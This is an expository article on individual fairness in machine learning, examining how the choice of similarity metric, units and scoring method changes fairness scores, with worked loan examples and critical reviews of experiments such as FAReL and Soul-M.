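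Two metrics often can't be ranked like this, because each is larger for some pairs. A model can then pass under either one and fail under the other. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, discuss advertisers for different products who compete to show an ad to the same person. Two people who are equally qualified for a job are at distance zero for the job advertiser, but they may be far apart for a grocery delivery service if only one of them is likely to order. A difference in treatment that is fair for groceries is therefore unfair for jobs, and competition between the advertisers can create such a difference in who sees the job ad. Suppose the grocery ad wins whenever both advertisers bid. The grocery service bids for one person with probability 0.5 and for the other with probability 0.2, and the job advertiser bids for both with probability 0.8. The two people see the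 job ad with probabilities of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$ and $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. Each advertiser bids fairly under its own metric, but the two equally qualified people's chances of seeing the job ad differ by 0.24.

Larger distances affect the fairness scores differently. The largest Lipschitz ratio can only fall when distances grow. The consistency score depends only on who is nearest to whom, so it stays the same if every distance doubles, but it can rise or fall if some distances grow more than others.

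### Every model is fair under some metric

For any model at all, there is a metric under which it satisfies individual fairness. Define the distance between two people as the difference in how the model treats them:

$$d_M(x, y) = D(M(x), M(y)).$$

If the metric is the difference between two people's predictions, the fairness condition holds with equality for every pair. In the loan example, this metric puts A and C 0.05 apart and A and B 0.40 apart. A university that discriminates by race can therefore always produce a metric under which its admissions model passes. Calling a model individually fair is uninformative until someone names the metric and defends it.

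Yeom and Fredrikson use this fact to start from a model and look for the metric that describes it most tightly. They suggest that people may find it easier to judge whether a given metric is reasonable than to construct one. They call a metric minimal for a model if the model is fair under it but not under any other metric in the same family that is as small or smaller for every pair. Among all possible metrics, $d_M$ is the only minimal one. If a metric is smaller than $d_M$ for some pair, the model isn't fair under it, because the model treats that pair more differently than the metric allows. Any other metric under which the model is fair must therefore be at least as large as $d_M$ for every pair, so it isn't minimal.

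Unfortunately, $d_M$ is exactly as complicated as the model, and a regulator who can't understand the model won't understand its minimal metric either. Yeom and Fredrikson therefore restrict the search to a family that people can read, the weighted $L^p$ distances:

$$d(x, y) = \left( \sum_i w_i \, |x_i - y_i|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives a weighted Manhattan distance and $p = 2$ a weighted Euclidean one. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a coefficient $\beta_i$ and adds up the results, they prove that the only minimal metric in this family is the weighted Manhattan distance whose weights are the absolute values of the coefficients:

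$$d(x, y) = \sum_i |\beta_i| \, |x_i - y_i|$$

The model is fair under this metric because the absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values of its terms. No rival in the family can give any pair of people a smaller distance and still keep the model fair. If one did, we could replace one of the pair with an imaginary person who differs from the other by as much as before on each feature, but always in the direction that raises the prediction. Neither distance would change, because both depend only on the sizes of the differences. But the effects of the features would now all add up, so the difference in prediction would equal the distance under the original metric, which is more than the distance under the rival.

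Suppose a lender's model adds 0.01 to the chance of approval for each £1,000 of income and 0.02 for each year at an address, and subtracts 0.10 for living in a certain district. Its minimal metric is

$$0.01 \times |\text{income gap in £1,000s}| + 0.02 \times |\text{gap in years}| + 0.10 \times (1 \text{ if only one lives in the district}).$$

This shows that living in the district counts for as much as £10,000 of income, and anyone can ask the lender why. For some pairs, the metric's distance is larger than the difference in predictions. If one applicant has £10,000 more income than another but five fewer years at an address, they get the same prediction, although the metric puts them 0.20 apart. The distance has to be that large because the metric treats this pair the same as one where a single applicant has both the higher income and the extra five years, and that pair's predictions differ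 by 0.20.

If a model is fair under a minimal metric that puts people who differ only in race at distance zero, it doesn't use race directly, but it may still use proxies such as postcode.

Neural networks have no such simple formula, so for them Yeom and Fredrikson fit the model to the metric. Their method runs the network on many randomly altered copies of a person's record and uses the share of copies that get each answer as that person's chance of getting it. For any weighted $L^p$ metric, they give a distribution of random changes that makes any network's results fair under that metric. The changes have to be larger when the metric's distances are smaller. In the extreme case, the changes completely obscure the record and everyone gets the same chances, which is fair under any metric but useless for making decisions.

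### Changing the units of income

The choice of metric can come down to the units used for a feature. The earlier calculation for the three loan applicants used income in thousands of pounds. If income is in pounds instead, the distance between A and B, who differ by £1,000 and eight years, is $\sqrt{1000^2 + 8^2} = 1000.03$, and the other distances change as follows.

| Pair | Distance with income in thousands | Distance with income in pounds |
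|---|---|---|
| A–B | 8.06 | 1,000.03 |
| A–C | 8.00 | 8,000.00 |
| B–C | 10.63 | 7,000.00 |

The eight years between A and B made up nearly all of the distance between them in the first column and almost none of it in the second. A's nearest neighbour is now B instead of C, and C's is now B instead of A. Here are the gaps in prediction between each applicant and their nearest neighbour:

| Applicant | Nearest, in thousands | Gap | Nearest, in pounds | Gap |
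|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.05 | B | 0.40 |
| B | A | 0.40 | A | 0.40 |
| C | A | 0.05 | B | 0.35 |
| Average | | 0.167 | | 0.383 |

The consistency score is one minus the average gap, so it falls from 0.833 to 0.617. The model, the applicants and their predictions are unchanged.

The choice of units sets the number of years at an address, $w$, that counts as much as £1,000 of income. A is $8w$ from C and $\sqrt{w^2 + 64}$ from B, so A's nearest neighbour changes from C to B when $w$ rises above 1.008. C is $8w$ from A and $\sqrt{49w^2 + 64}$ from B, so C's nearest neighbour changes from A to B when $w$ rises above 2.07. The consistency score is 0.833 when $w$ is below 1.008, 0.717 between the two values and 0.617 above 2.07. An analyst can therefore get the highest score by choosing a $w$ below 1.008.

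Rescaling the other settings to match the new units doesn't fix this. The model passed the Lipschitz condition with $L = 0.05$ when income was in thousands. Dividing $L$ by 1,000 gives 0.00005, which lets A and B differ by only 0.05, and the model now fails. For the graph score, raising the threshold for joining people from 9 to 9,000 joins all three applicants instead of two pairs, and the score worsens from 0.1625 to 0.285. If the threshold stays at 9, no applicants are joined and the model gets a perfect score of 0.

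Standardising the columns, Gower's distance and the Mahalanobis distance all remove the dependence on units, but each replaces the old $w$ with its own. Software can make this choice hard to notice. The consistency function in AIF360 takes the features, the predictions and the number of neighbours but not a distance, so whoever prepares the columns also chooses the metric. The effect of the metric varies by task. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), for instance, found that changing the distance had a limited effect in a hiring task and a larger one in fraud detection.

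### Nearest neighbours in many dimensions

Three applicants with two features each are easy to check by hand. A real lender may record dozens of features, and with that many it is harder to tell from the distances between people who is near whom.

The squared Euclidean distance between two people is a sum with one term per feature. If the features are independent and vary about equally, the average of this sum grows in proportion to the number of features, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. Adding features therefore makes the distances more alike relative to their average. For features spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 84% of its average with two features, 17% with 50 features and 4% with 1,000.

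Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved a general version of this in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999). Take a fixed number of people and let the number of features, $m$, grow. Let $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ be the distances from one person to the nearest and the farthest of the others. If the variance of the distances, relative to their average size, shrinks to zero as $m$ grows, then for every $\epsilon > 0$

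$$\Pr[\, d_{\max} \le (1 + \epsilon) \, d_{\min} \,] \to 1.$$

The proof starts by dividing each distance by the average. Under the assumption, each ratio gets arbitrarily close to 1 with probability approaching 1. Since the number of people is fixed, the smallest and largest ratios also approach 1, and so does their quotient.

Beyer and colleagues call a search for the nearest neighbour unstable, for a given $\epsilon$, if most people are less than $1 + \epsilon$ times as far away as the nearest one. They found that the contrast between near and far can fade with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. Correlation between features doesn't necessarily prevent this. In one of their examples, every feature is correlated with every other, and the condition of their theorem still holds.

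*Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) reports distances among 10,000 random points with 50 features, each between 0 and 1. The median distance from a point to its nearest neighbour was 1.97 and the average distance between two points was 2.87, so the nearest neighbour was typically more than two thirds as far away as an average point. With only two features, the nearest neighbour would be about 0.005 away and a typical point about 0.52.

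If the neighbours in an audit were effectively random and $k$ were large enough, the mean prediction of anyone's neighbours would be close to the mean for the whole dataset. The consistency score would then measure only how spread out the predictions are. A lender that gives half its applicants 0.2 and the other half 0.8 would score about 0.7, regardless of which applicants were in each half. Similarly, if all pairs were roughly the same distance apart, the Lipschitz condition would limit only the gap between the highest and lowest predictions.

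Real data is often less extreme than this. Beyer and colleagues warn against concluding that nearest neighbours are never meaningful in high dimensions. Their theorem doesn't apply when all the features move together, since people then lie along a line however many columns the data has. Nearest neighbours are also meaningful when people fall into tight clusters and the search only has to find the right cluster. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that many datasets with a large number of columns vary in only a few independent ways, which greatly weakens the effect, and that nearest-neighbour predictions often remain fairly accurate.

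The theorem is also about relative distances. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* points out that the gap between the nearest and the farthest neighbour grows more slowly than the distance to the nearest one, but need not shrink to zero. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) studied cases in which the relative contrast vanishes and measurement noise affects every feature. In some of them, a person's record still very probably had the correct neighbour, because useful differences grew fast enough compared with the noise.

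So an auditor can't judge from the number of columns alone whether the neighbours can be trusted. The auditor can check directly by perturbing the records slightly and seeing whether the neighbours stay the same. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025), which studies searches in large databases, defines stability this way. It proves that a large enough penalty for mismatches on a chosen attribute can make an unstable search stable. An auditor could do the same by requiring, for example, that neighbours have applied for the same type of loan. But this requirement is also a choice of metric and would need a better justification than stability.

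### What the condition leaves open

Even when everyone accepts the metric, the Lipschitz condition limits only the gaps between predictions, not where the predictions lie or who gets the higher one.

The college that rejects every applicant satisfies individual fairness under any similarity metric, so a better metric could not rule it out. Fleisher adds a second case, in which people receive different predictions. A system that predicts how likely people are to reoffend satisfies the condition. Its makers then raise everyone's predicted risk by the same large amount, for no reason. The differences between people's predictions stay the same, so the system still satisfies the condition.

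A defender might say that these cases are unjust or harmful but not unfair. Fleisher replies that justice and fairness are hard to separate, that fair treatment has to be justifiable to the people who receive it, and that a notion of fairness that permitted such systems would do little to make them more ethical. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, adds that rejecting everyone need not be discrimination, since it puts no group at a disadvantage relative to another, and that it has serious drawbacks for anyone who needs an accurate system. Both cases refute the claim that the condition is sufficient for fairness. They are less worrying in practice, because comparing the predictions with actual outcomes would expose both systems.

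Räz's own constructions are harder to detect, because they leave the predictions partly accurate and hurt one group more than another. They rest on a simple observation. Suppose a model satisfies the condition and someone then changes its predictions by a rule $\varphi$ that never increases the gap between two predictions. The new model also satisfies the condition, since

$$|\varphi(f(x)) - \varphi(f(y))| \le |f(x) - f(y)| \le d(x, y).$$

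Refusing everyone and adding a constant are both rules of this kind, and so are two rules that target a range of predictions. Flattening gives everyone in the range the prediction at its lower end and moves everyone above it down by the width of the range. Folding reverses the order of the people within the range and moves everyone above it down by twice its width. Folding works like creasing a paper ruler in two places: no two marks end up further apart than they were along the ruler. For a range from 0.5 to 0.6, the two rules give:

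| Original prediction | After flattening | After folding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

After folding, the applicant who had 0.58 is behind the applicants who had 0.52 and 0.45.

Räz proves that either rule lowers one group's average prediction at least as much as another's if the first group is more common throughout the range and both have the same share of people above it. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 20 of them with predictions above 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, the first group has 40 applicants and the second has 10, both spread evenly. Flattening lowers predictions by an average of 0.05 within the range and by 0.10 above it. The first group's average falls by $(40 \times 0.05 + 20 \times 0.10)/100 = 0.04$ and the second group's by 0.025. Folding doubles these drops to 0.08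 and 0.05. It also reverses the order of all 780 pairs of applicants from the first group within the range, compared with 45 pairs from the second.

The manipulation works only if the groups are distributed differently. It also hurts members of the other group who are in or above the range, so it is a poor tool for someone who wants to spare that group entirely. Comparing the groups' average predictions before and after would reveal the manipulation. Checking that better applicants still rank higher would expose folding but not flattening, because flattening never reverses the order of two people. Flattening might also happen by accident when a lender sorts people into risk bands. Räz concludes that fairness may require a model to preserve order as well as limit gaps, and that individual fairness should be combined with comparisons between groups.

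Räz's other result concerns the features. If they include something unique to each person, such as a fingerprint or a DNA sequence, no two people have the same record. If the metric also puts any two people with different records at distance 1, then everyone is at distance 1 from everyone else, and every model satisfies the condition.

Few people would propose that metric, but Räz argues that other metrics can cause the same problem if they give enough weight to features that set individuals apart. A metric with finer gradations can do this by degrees, as the Manhattan distance on 20 features did above, where many small differences added up to complete freedom in how to treat people. Detailed records let a lender recognise relevant differences between people, but they also provide a reason to treat any two people differently. Räz finds the same pattern in a version of the condition that ignores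 features and requires equal treatment only for people with exactly the same chances of, say, doing well in a job. With detailed records, hardly any two people have exactly the same chances, so this version also requires little.

### How far an error in the metric can mislead

The Lipschitz condition limits the effect of small errors in the metric. The argument that Friedler and colleagues made about records and underlying qualities applies to any estimated metric. If the estimate $\hat{d}$ differs from the true metric $d$ by at most $e$ for every pair of people, a model that is fair under $\hat{d}$ violates the true condition by at most $e$, or by at most $L \times e$ if the condition multiplies the distance by a constant $L$.

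Only overestimated distances weaken the fairness guarantee. Ilvento (2019) points out in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* that a model that is fair under distances that are too small is also fair under the true ones, by the same monotonicity argument. The guarantee therefore only requires that $\hat{d}$ never exceed $d$ by more than $e$. An auditor who knows $e$ can eliminate overestimates by subtracting $e$ from every estimated distance and replacing negative results with zero. For example, if the true distance is 0.10, the estimate is 0.13 and $e$ is 0.05, the corrected limit is 0.08, which is below 0.10.

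The correction leaves less room to treat people differently. Two people with an estimated distance of 0.04 have a corrected distance of zero and must get identical treatment, even if they really differ. If $e$ is large, the corrected metric comes close to requiring the same prediction for everyone. Ilvento therefore also measures an approximation's usefulness by the share of pairs that keep at least a given fraction of their true distance.

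Olson and colleagues tested the idea with metrics they generated themselves, so they knew the true metric. They trained models to be fair under an estimate of it and measured unfairness based on the models' errors for similar people. On all five datasets, measured unfairness differed by less than 1% between the estimated and the true metric.

The guarantee requires the bound $e$ to hold for every pair, so a small average error isn't enough. If treatment is measured as a probability and $e$ is 1 or more, every model satisfies the guarantee. It is meant for cases where people agree on what the distance should be but have measured it imperfectly. If a lender and a regulator disagree about whether a salary gap between men and women should count, their metrics may differ widely for many pairs, and the bound then gives neither of them any assurance that a model built to the other's metric is fair.

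It also limits the size of a violation but not the Lipschitz ratio. Suppose two people's predictions differ by 0.02, and their distance is measured as 0.02 when it is really 0.01. The error conceals a violation of only 0.01, but the true ratio is 2 instead of 1.

Scores based on nearest neighbours have no comparable guarantee. They rank people by distance, so a tiny error in a distance can change the ranking when two people are almost equally far away. The effect on the score then depends on how much those two people's predictions differ, not on the size of the error.

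Four hypothetical applicants sit at the corners of a rectangle, with one feature running across and the other running up. The model predicts 0 for the two on the left and 1 for the two on the right. If the rectangle is 1.01 wide and 1.00 high, everyone's nearest neighbour is directly above or below them and has the same prediction, so the consistency score with one neighbour is 1, the best possible. Changing the rectangle to 1.00 wide and 1.01 high makes everyone's nearest neighbour the applicant across from them, who has the opposite prediction, and the score falls to 0, the worst possible. No distance changes by more than 0.01, and the largest Lipschitz ratio rises only from 0.99 to 1.00.

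The loan example has the same weakness, since C was A's nearest neighbour by a margin of only 0.06. Errors of 0.04 in opposite directions would make B the nearest and lower the consistency score to 0.717, but they would change the limit in the Lipschitz condition with $L = 0.05$ by only 0.002. If each distance can be off by up to $e$, a person's nearest neighbour is guaranteed to stay the same only if the second-nearest is more than $2e$ further away. Using more neighbours reduces the effect of a single swap, since one neighbour out of $k$ can move the mean by at most $1/k$, but an error in the metric can swap several neighbours at once for many people.

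When the graph score counts only pairs within a distance threshold, a small error can add or remove the entire contribution of a pair near that threshold. Letting similarity fade gradually to zero instead would avoid this jump.

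## How far fairness scores move in experiments when the metric changes

An example with a few invented applicants is enough to show that a fairness score can depend on the metric, but measuring how much the score usually changes with the metric requires experiments on larger datasets.

### Swapping the distance in hiring and fraud detection

*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* contains the most direct test. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In one simulation, the agent builds a team of 100 employees by hiring or rejecting applicants one at a time. The applicants' ages, qualifications and languages follow official statistics for the Belgian population. In the other, the agent monitors a week of credit card transactions, about a tenth of them fraudulent, and decides when to ask a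 customer for a second proof of identity.

The researchers trained agents to do these jobs well while treating men and women equally in hiring, and customers from two continents equally in fraud detection. They then scored ten of the resulting policies in each simulation for individual fairness, using different metrics that all left out the protected attributes.

One metric was the Bray-Curtis distance, which comes from a 1957 study of forests in Wisconsin:

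$$d_{\text{BC}}(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j |x_j - y_j|}{\sum_j |x_j + y_j|}$$

It divides the total difference between two records by their total size, so the same difference counts for less between large values. If payment amount were the only feature, £10 and £20 would be 10/30 = 0.33 apart, and £1,010 and £1,020 would be 10/2,030 = 0.005 apart.

The second metric, HEOM, adds up the differences between two records' numbers and adds 1 for every categorical field on which they disagree. The paper then converts the total $h$ into $e^{-0.1h}$, which is 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. A third metric, HMOM, was meant to be a variant of HEOM, but the two printed formulas are equivalent and the results agree to the last digit for all 20 policies, so the experiment compared only two distinct metrics.

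FAReL uses two fairness scores. The pairwise score is the average of $d(x, y) - D(M(x), M(y))$ over all pairs of people, minus 1. The other is a version of the consistency score with five neighbours. For both, 0 is the best result, and the published figures are totals over a whole run.

| Range over ten policies | Hiring | Fraud detection |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise score, Bray-Curtis | −140 to −70 | −689 to −563 |
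| Pairwise score, HEOM | −98 to −40 | −148 to −125 |
| Consistency score, Bray-Curtis | −69 to −16 | −506 to −420 |
| Consistency score, HEOM | −74 to −18 | −516 to −416 |

The pairwise scores fit the paper's conclusion that the choice of metric mattered more in fraud detection than in hiring. In hiring, changing the metric moved a policy's score by 30 to 44 points, less than the 70-point gap between the best and worst policies under Bray-Curtis. In fraud detection, it moved a policy's score by 438 to 549 points, while the policies' scores differed by at most 126.

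The order of the policies also changed more in fraud detection than in hiring. With ten policies there are 45 pairs to compare. Switching metrics changed which policy scored as fairer in one pair in hiring and in 15 pairs in fraud detection. In fraud detection, the policy that came last under Bray-Curtis came fifth under HEOM, but the top policy was the same under both metrics.

Changing the metric moved the consistency score by at most 8 points in hiring and 11 in fraud detection. Both changes are small compared with the differences between policies, so the consistency score doesn't show the same contrast.

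### What may explain the contrast

One likely reason is that the simulations use different kinds of features. Bray-Curtis subtracts every feature as if it were an amount, while HEOM only checks whether categories match. Most of the job applicants' features are yes-or-no, such as whether someone speaks French, and for these the two methods give the same difference of 0 or 1. Transactions, however, have features such as merchant and currency. If merchants are coded as numbers, merchants 3 and 40 differ by 37 under Bray-Curtis but only by 1 under HEOM.

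The pairwise score itself is probably another reason. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so the score equals

$$-1 + (\text{average distance}) - (\text{average difference in treatment}).$$

Only the last term depends on how the agent treats people, and it is the same under every metric. The gap between a policy's Bray-Curtis and HEOM scores therefore comes only from the difference between the two metrics' average distances. An agent could swap the treatment of its best and worst applicants without changing the score, because the average difference in treatment would stay the same. The Lipschitz condition doesn't have this weakness, because it compares treatment with distance separately for each pair.

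The HEOM value also rises as applicants become more similar, whereas the Bray-Curtis value falls. Two identical applicants who receive identical treatment contribute $-1 + 1 - 0 = 0$ under HEOM, the best possible result. Under Bray-Curtis their distance is 0, so they contribute −1. If the software follows the printed formulas, part of the large difference in fraud detection comes from these opposite scales and not from differences in which transactions each metric treats as similar.

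The policies' ranking can still change, because each policy ends up with a different set of people. A fraud agent that requires proof too often drives customers away, which affects both the number of transactions in the total and the average distance between them.

The choice of fairness score made a clearer difference than the choice of metric. In fraud detection, agents were clearly fairer by the score they had trained on. Pairwise totals were between −121 and −110 for agents trained on the pairwise score, and between −710 and −666 for agents trained on the consistency score. Consistency totals were between −423 and −385 for agents trained on the pairwise score, and between −261 and −220 for agents trained on the consistency score.

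### Estimating the effect of small errors in the similarities

FAReL changed the metric after training. When a metric is used during training, an error in it changes the model's predictions. *On the Sensitivity of Individual Fairness* (He, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Soul-M, a method for estimating this change.

They start from a model that uses the graph score as a penalty. It chooses the predictions $y$ that minimise

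$$\ell(y) + \alpha \, y^\top L_S \, y.$$

Here $\ell$ measures how badly the predictions do their job, and $y^\top L_S \, y$ is the graph score for the similarities $S$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much fairness counts. The obvious way to find the effect of an error $\Delta S$ in the similarities is to train the model again with the wrong values, but this is slow. Soul-M instead uses an influence function, a statistical tool that estimates how a solution responds to a small change in the problem:

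1. At the best predictions $y^*$, the slope of the total is zero, so $\nabla \ell(y^*) + 2\alpha L_S \, y^* = 0$.
2. The error changes $L_S$ by $L_{\Delta S}$ and moves the best predictions by an unknown amount $\Delta y$. The slope has to be zero again at the new predictions.
3. If the changes are small, the slope of $\ell$ changes by about $H \Delta y$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\ell$. Ignoring products of two small changes leaves $(H + 2\alpha L_S)\,\Delta y + 2\alpha L_{\Delta S} \, y^* \approx 0$.
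4. Solving for the unknown gives

$$\Delta y \approx -2\alpha \, (H + 2\alpha L_S)^{-1} L_{\Delta S} \, y^*.$$

The derivation requires $\ell$ to be smooth and strictly convex, which means it curves upwards everywhere. Inverting the matrix directly would take too long for a large dataset, so He and colleagues approximate the result by repeated multiplication. In common cases, the time this takes grows in proportion to the number of non-zero similarities.

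Suppose a lender's original model gives two applicants predictions of 0.30 and 0.70. Let $\ell$ be half the sum of the squared changes to these predictions, and let $\alpha$ be 0.25. If the applicants' similarity is $s$, the gap between their new predictions is $0.4/(1 + s)$, which is 0.20 at $s = 1$. Raising $s$ from 1 to 1.1 reduces the gap by 0.0095, and the formula estimates 0.0100, which is 5% too high. Raising $s$ from 1 to 2 reduces the gap by 0.067, but the formula estimates 0.100, which is 50% too high. The method is therefore better suited to small errors in a metric than to replacing one metric with another.

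### The PageRank results

He and colleagues tested the estimate on five networks: one of proteins (PPI), one of Twitch users, one of Facebook pages and two of physicists who have co-written papers (CondMat and AstroPh). One task was PageRank, a ranking method made famous by Google's search engine. It scores each member of a network by the share of time that someone following links at random would spend there.

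For each network, the researchers built one set of similarities with the Jaccard formula and another with the cosine formula. They changed the similarities at random, trained again and compared the actual changes in PageRank scores with the estimated changes. The table gives the largest change for any member of the network. The error rate is the largest error in the estimate for any member, divided by the largest actual change.

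| Network | Jaccard: actual | Estimated | Error rate | Cosine: actual | Estimated | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPI | $2.88 \times 10^{-8}$ | $5.38 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.872 | $1.08 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.71 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.997 |
| Twitch | $3.07 \times 10^{-8}$ | $5.56 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.810 | 33.1 | 1.32 | 1.001 |
| Facebook | $2.86 \times 10^{-9}$ | $5.27 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.734 | 68.6 | 8.17 | 0.999 |
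| CondMat | $4.37 \times 10^{-9}$ | $7.78 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.781 | 6,252,542 | 1,250,906 | 0.996 |
| AstroPh | $2.36 \times 10^{-9}$ | $4.30 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.843 | $6.09 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3.37 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.998 |

He and colleagues call this a good approximation, mainly because the estimated and actual changes are usually within a factor of ten of each other. The error rates don't support that description. Guessing that nothing would change gives an error rate of exactly 1, and the cosine estimates are no better by this measure.

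The Jaccard estimates are useful despite their high error rates. They are all between 1.78 and 1.87 times the actual change. For PPI, Twitch and CondMat, the error rate equals the overshoot. The PPI estimate, for example, is 87% too large and has an error rate of 0.87. This is only possible if the member with the largest estimated change also has the largest actual change, in the same direction, so the estimates identified the most affected member in these three networks. A misplaced factor of two might explain the overshoot, because the paper's general formula contains $2\alpha L_S$ while its version for PageRank contains $\alpha L_S$.

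The three huge values under cosine similarity can't be real changes in PageRank scores. With the fairness penalty, the scores are

$$y^* = (1 - p)\,(I - pA + 2\alpha L_S)^{-1} e,$$

where $A$ describes the links, $p$ is a constant between 0 and 1, and $e$ holds the starting shares, which normally add up to 1. As long as no similarity is negative, the penalty can only shrink the solution, so the length of the vector $y^*$ is at most that of $e$. No score can then exceed 1, and no score can change by more than 2, let alone by six million. Either the calculation failed to settle on an answer, or the random changes made some similarities negative and left the problem without a proper solution.

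Another experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. It also altered cosine similarities on these networks, though perhaps by different amounts, and no PageRank score changed by more than 0.001. For CondMat, the largest change was 0.0001.

Excluding the three impossible values leaves only PPI and AstroPh for comparing the two formulas. Scores changed 3.8 times as much under cosine similarity as under Jaccard similarity in PPI, and 2.6 times as much in AstroPh. Even so, the changes were tiny. The average score in PPI is 1/3,890 (about 0.00026), and the largest change under Jaccard similarity was about 0.01% of that.

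He and colleagues also tested spectral clustering, which divides a network into groups. Here cosine similarity gave the smaller change in four of the five networks, so neither formula is more stable for every task. The estimates had error rates between 0.05 and 0.34 in five of the ten cases and between 0.88 and 1 in the other five.

### A stable score can hide large changes

The same paper reports what happened to the graph score itself when the similarities changed, and the result depended heavily on the task.

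Three of its datasets are tables, used to classify mushrooms, chemicals and room occupancy. Altering the cosine similarities changed the graph score by 0.4%, 4.4% and 0.6%, respectively. But single predictions changed by as much as 0.09 for the mushrooms, 0.15 for the chemicals and 0.25 for the room data. In a model that decides on loans, a change of 0.25 would move one applicant's chance of approval by 25 percentage points, while the fairness score moved by only 0.6%. The graph score adds up thousands of pairs, so one person has little influence on it.

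In PageRank the reverse happened. The graph score became 5 to 11 times smaller, which counts as an improvement in fairness, although no ranking score changed by more than 0.001. Only the similarities had changed. Under Jaccard similarity, the quality of the top 50 places also fell in all five networks. In AstroPh, for instance, it fell from 0.88 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. He and colleagues treat such changes as a possible attack and propose a training method, Soul-A, that resists them.

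### Making the features coarser

An organisation can also alter the distances between people without changing the distance formula. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* used Euclidean distance throughout but made the records less specific, as organisations do to protect privacy. The best-known method, $k$-anonymity, replaces exact values with broader ones, such as an age of 34 with the band 30–39, and deletes some records until at least $k$ people share every remaining combination of values.

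The researchers applied this and two stricter methods to Adult, the records of 5,278 defendants in Florida and a sample of about 160,000 people from a US census survey. They trained a new model on each anonymised version and tested it on records coarsened in the same way. They repeated every experiment 40 times.

One of the fairness scores averages the differences in prediction between each person and their 100 nearest neighbours, with more weight on closer neighbours. Once $k$ reached 10, this score was almost 0, a perfect score. In the same experiments, the disparity between men and women grew. On Adult, the gap in their rates of favourable predictions rose from 0.38 with the original data to almost 0.68 at $k = 100$. Among people who actually had high incomes, the gap rose from 0.2 to nearly 0.8.

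Coarser records improve individual fairness almost automatically. Suppose two applicants are 34 and 38 years old and a model gives them chances of 0.4 and 0.6. If both records now read "30–39" and agree on everything else, the applicants are at distance zero, and any model that uses only these records has to give them the same prediction. The score improves because the model can no longer tell the two apart, whether or not the difference was relevant. The audit warns that such gains may not reflect fairer treatment and that organisations could use them to make a system look fair.

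The Lipschitz ratio, by contrast, got worse on Adult under $k$-anonymity for values of $k$ from 2 to 50, although it improved under some of the stricter methods. It may have worsened because coarsening can also shrink the distance between people who remain distinguishable. Ages 39 and 41 differ by 2, but if their age bands are coded as 3 and 4, they differ by only 1, so the same difference in prediction gives twice the ratio.

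Individual fairness scores also generally got worse when the researchers allowed the methods to remove up to 50% of the records instead of 10%. They attribute this to each person's nearest remaining neighbours being less similar to them when fewer records are left.

This audit is weaker evidence about metrics than its size suggests. Each model was trained on different data, so the results combine the effects of new distances and a new model. The text also contradicts itself about the census sample, saying in one place that the neighbour score generally worsened and in another that it improved on all three datasets.

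### The same name for different calculations

Comparing results between papers is even harder, because researchers calculate scores with the same name in different ways. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) says that Zemel and colleagues' consistency score uses Manhattan distance. Later papers use other distances, and the number of neighbours ranges from 5 to 100.

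| Source | Distance | Neighbours | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waller and colleagues | Manhattan | Any number | Yes-or-no decisions |
| Pérez-Peralta and colleagues | Euclidean | 5 | Predictions |
| *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* | Euclidean | 100 | Whether predictions are identical |
| *FAReL* | HEOM unless stated otherwise | 5 | Yes-or-no decisions |
| AIF360 | Not named in the documentation | 5 by default | Labels supplied by the user |

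The example of the three loan applicants shows how much such choices can matter. With one neighbour, their consistency score was 0.833 or 0.617, depending on the unit of income. With two neighbours, the score is 0.75 in either unit, because each applicant's neighbours are the other two, whatever their distance. In a larger dataset, the score gradually becomes less dependent on the metric as it includes more neighbours, but it also becomes a poorer measure of how people who are really similar are treated.

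Scoring decisions instead of probabilities also changes the fairness score. If the lender approves everyone with a prediction of at least 0.5, only B gets a loan. With one neighbour and income in thousands, A and C match their nearest neighbours and B doesn't, so the score is 0.667 instead of 0.833.

Software implementation can also change the score. The AIF360 documentation doesn't say whether a person counts as one of their own five neighbours. If they do, the neighbours' mean includes the person's own prediction, and the gap between that prediction and the mean is a fifth smaller than it would be with only the other four people.

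FAReL prints the consistency formula with the 2013 paper's error of using a sum instead of a mean. Under that formula, an agent that rejects everyone gets a perfect 0, but one that hires everyone gets $-|1 - 5|/5 = -0.8$, although it also treats everyone equally. In the audit of anonymisation, the formula for neighbourhood consistency counts how often neighbours receive the same prediction, so a higher value should be better, but the text treats a lower value as better.

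Pérez-Peralta and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Waller and colleagues as a study of how different metrics affect individual fairness. They report two of the concerns Waller and colleagues raise about the consistency score: averaging may obscure unfairness to individuals, and the score is sensitive to the underlying metric. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues still use the score because it is simple, but stress that users need to understand these pitfalls.

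### What follows for an auditor

These experiments don't support a general estimate of how much the metric matters. The clearest effects were on the pairwise score in fraud detection and the graph score in PageRank, and both have explanations largely unrelated to how people were treated. The consistency score changed little between metrics in both of FAReL's simulations, but that covers only two metrics and 20 policies. Many of the records He and colleagues used don't describe people.

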